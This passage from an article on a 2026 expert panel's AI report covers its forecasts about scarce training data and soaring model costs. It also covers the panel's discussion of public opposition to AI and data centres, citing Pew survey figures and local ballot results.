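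The 2026 panel nevertheless made a forecast similar to that of the first panel, which in 2016 expected researchers to run into the "inevitable limitations" of deep learning. The 2026 panel wrote that good training data are now scarce and that costs are becoming prohibitive. Infobae puts the cost of a leading model at about $5 million in 2021 and nearly $500 million in 2026. Another hundredfold rise would bring it to about $50 billion by 2031, which is a good reason to expect a change of method. The panel did not present these limits as reassuring, because it expected progress to continue through better algorithms and longer reasoning.

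The panel wrote at length about the public, whose fear had worried both Atkinson and the 2016 panel. It cited the Pew Research Center, which found that 56 percent of experts but only 17 percent of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. In May, University of Arizona graduates booed Schmidt when he spoke about AI. Constantin reported that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November. Atkinson had predicted such opposition in 2015 and blamed it on films and famous alarmists. The panel pointed instead to the strain that data centres put on supplies of electricity and fresh water, and to the billions of people who feel AI's effects but have had almost no say in how companies develop it.
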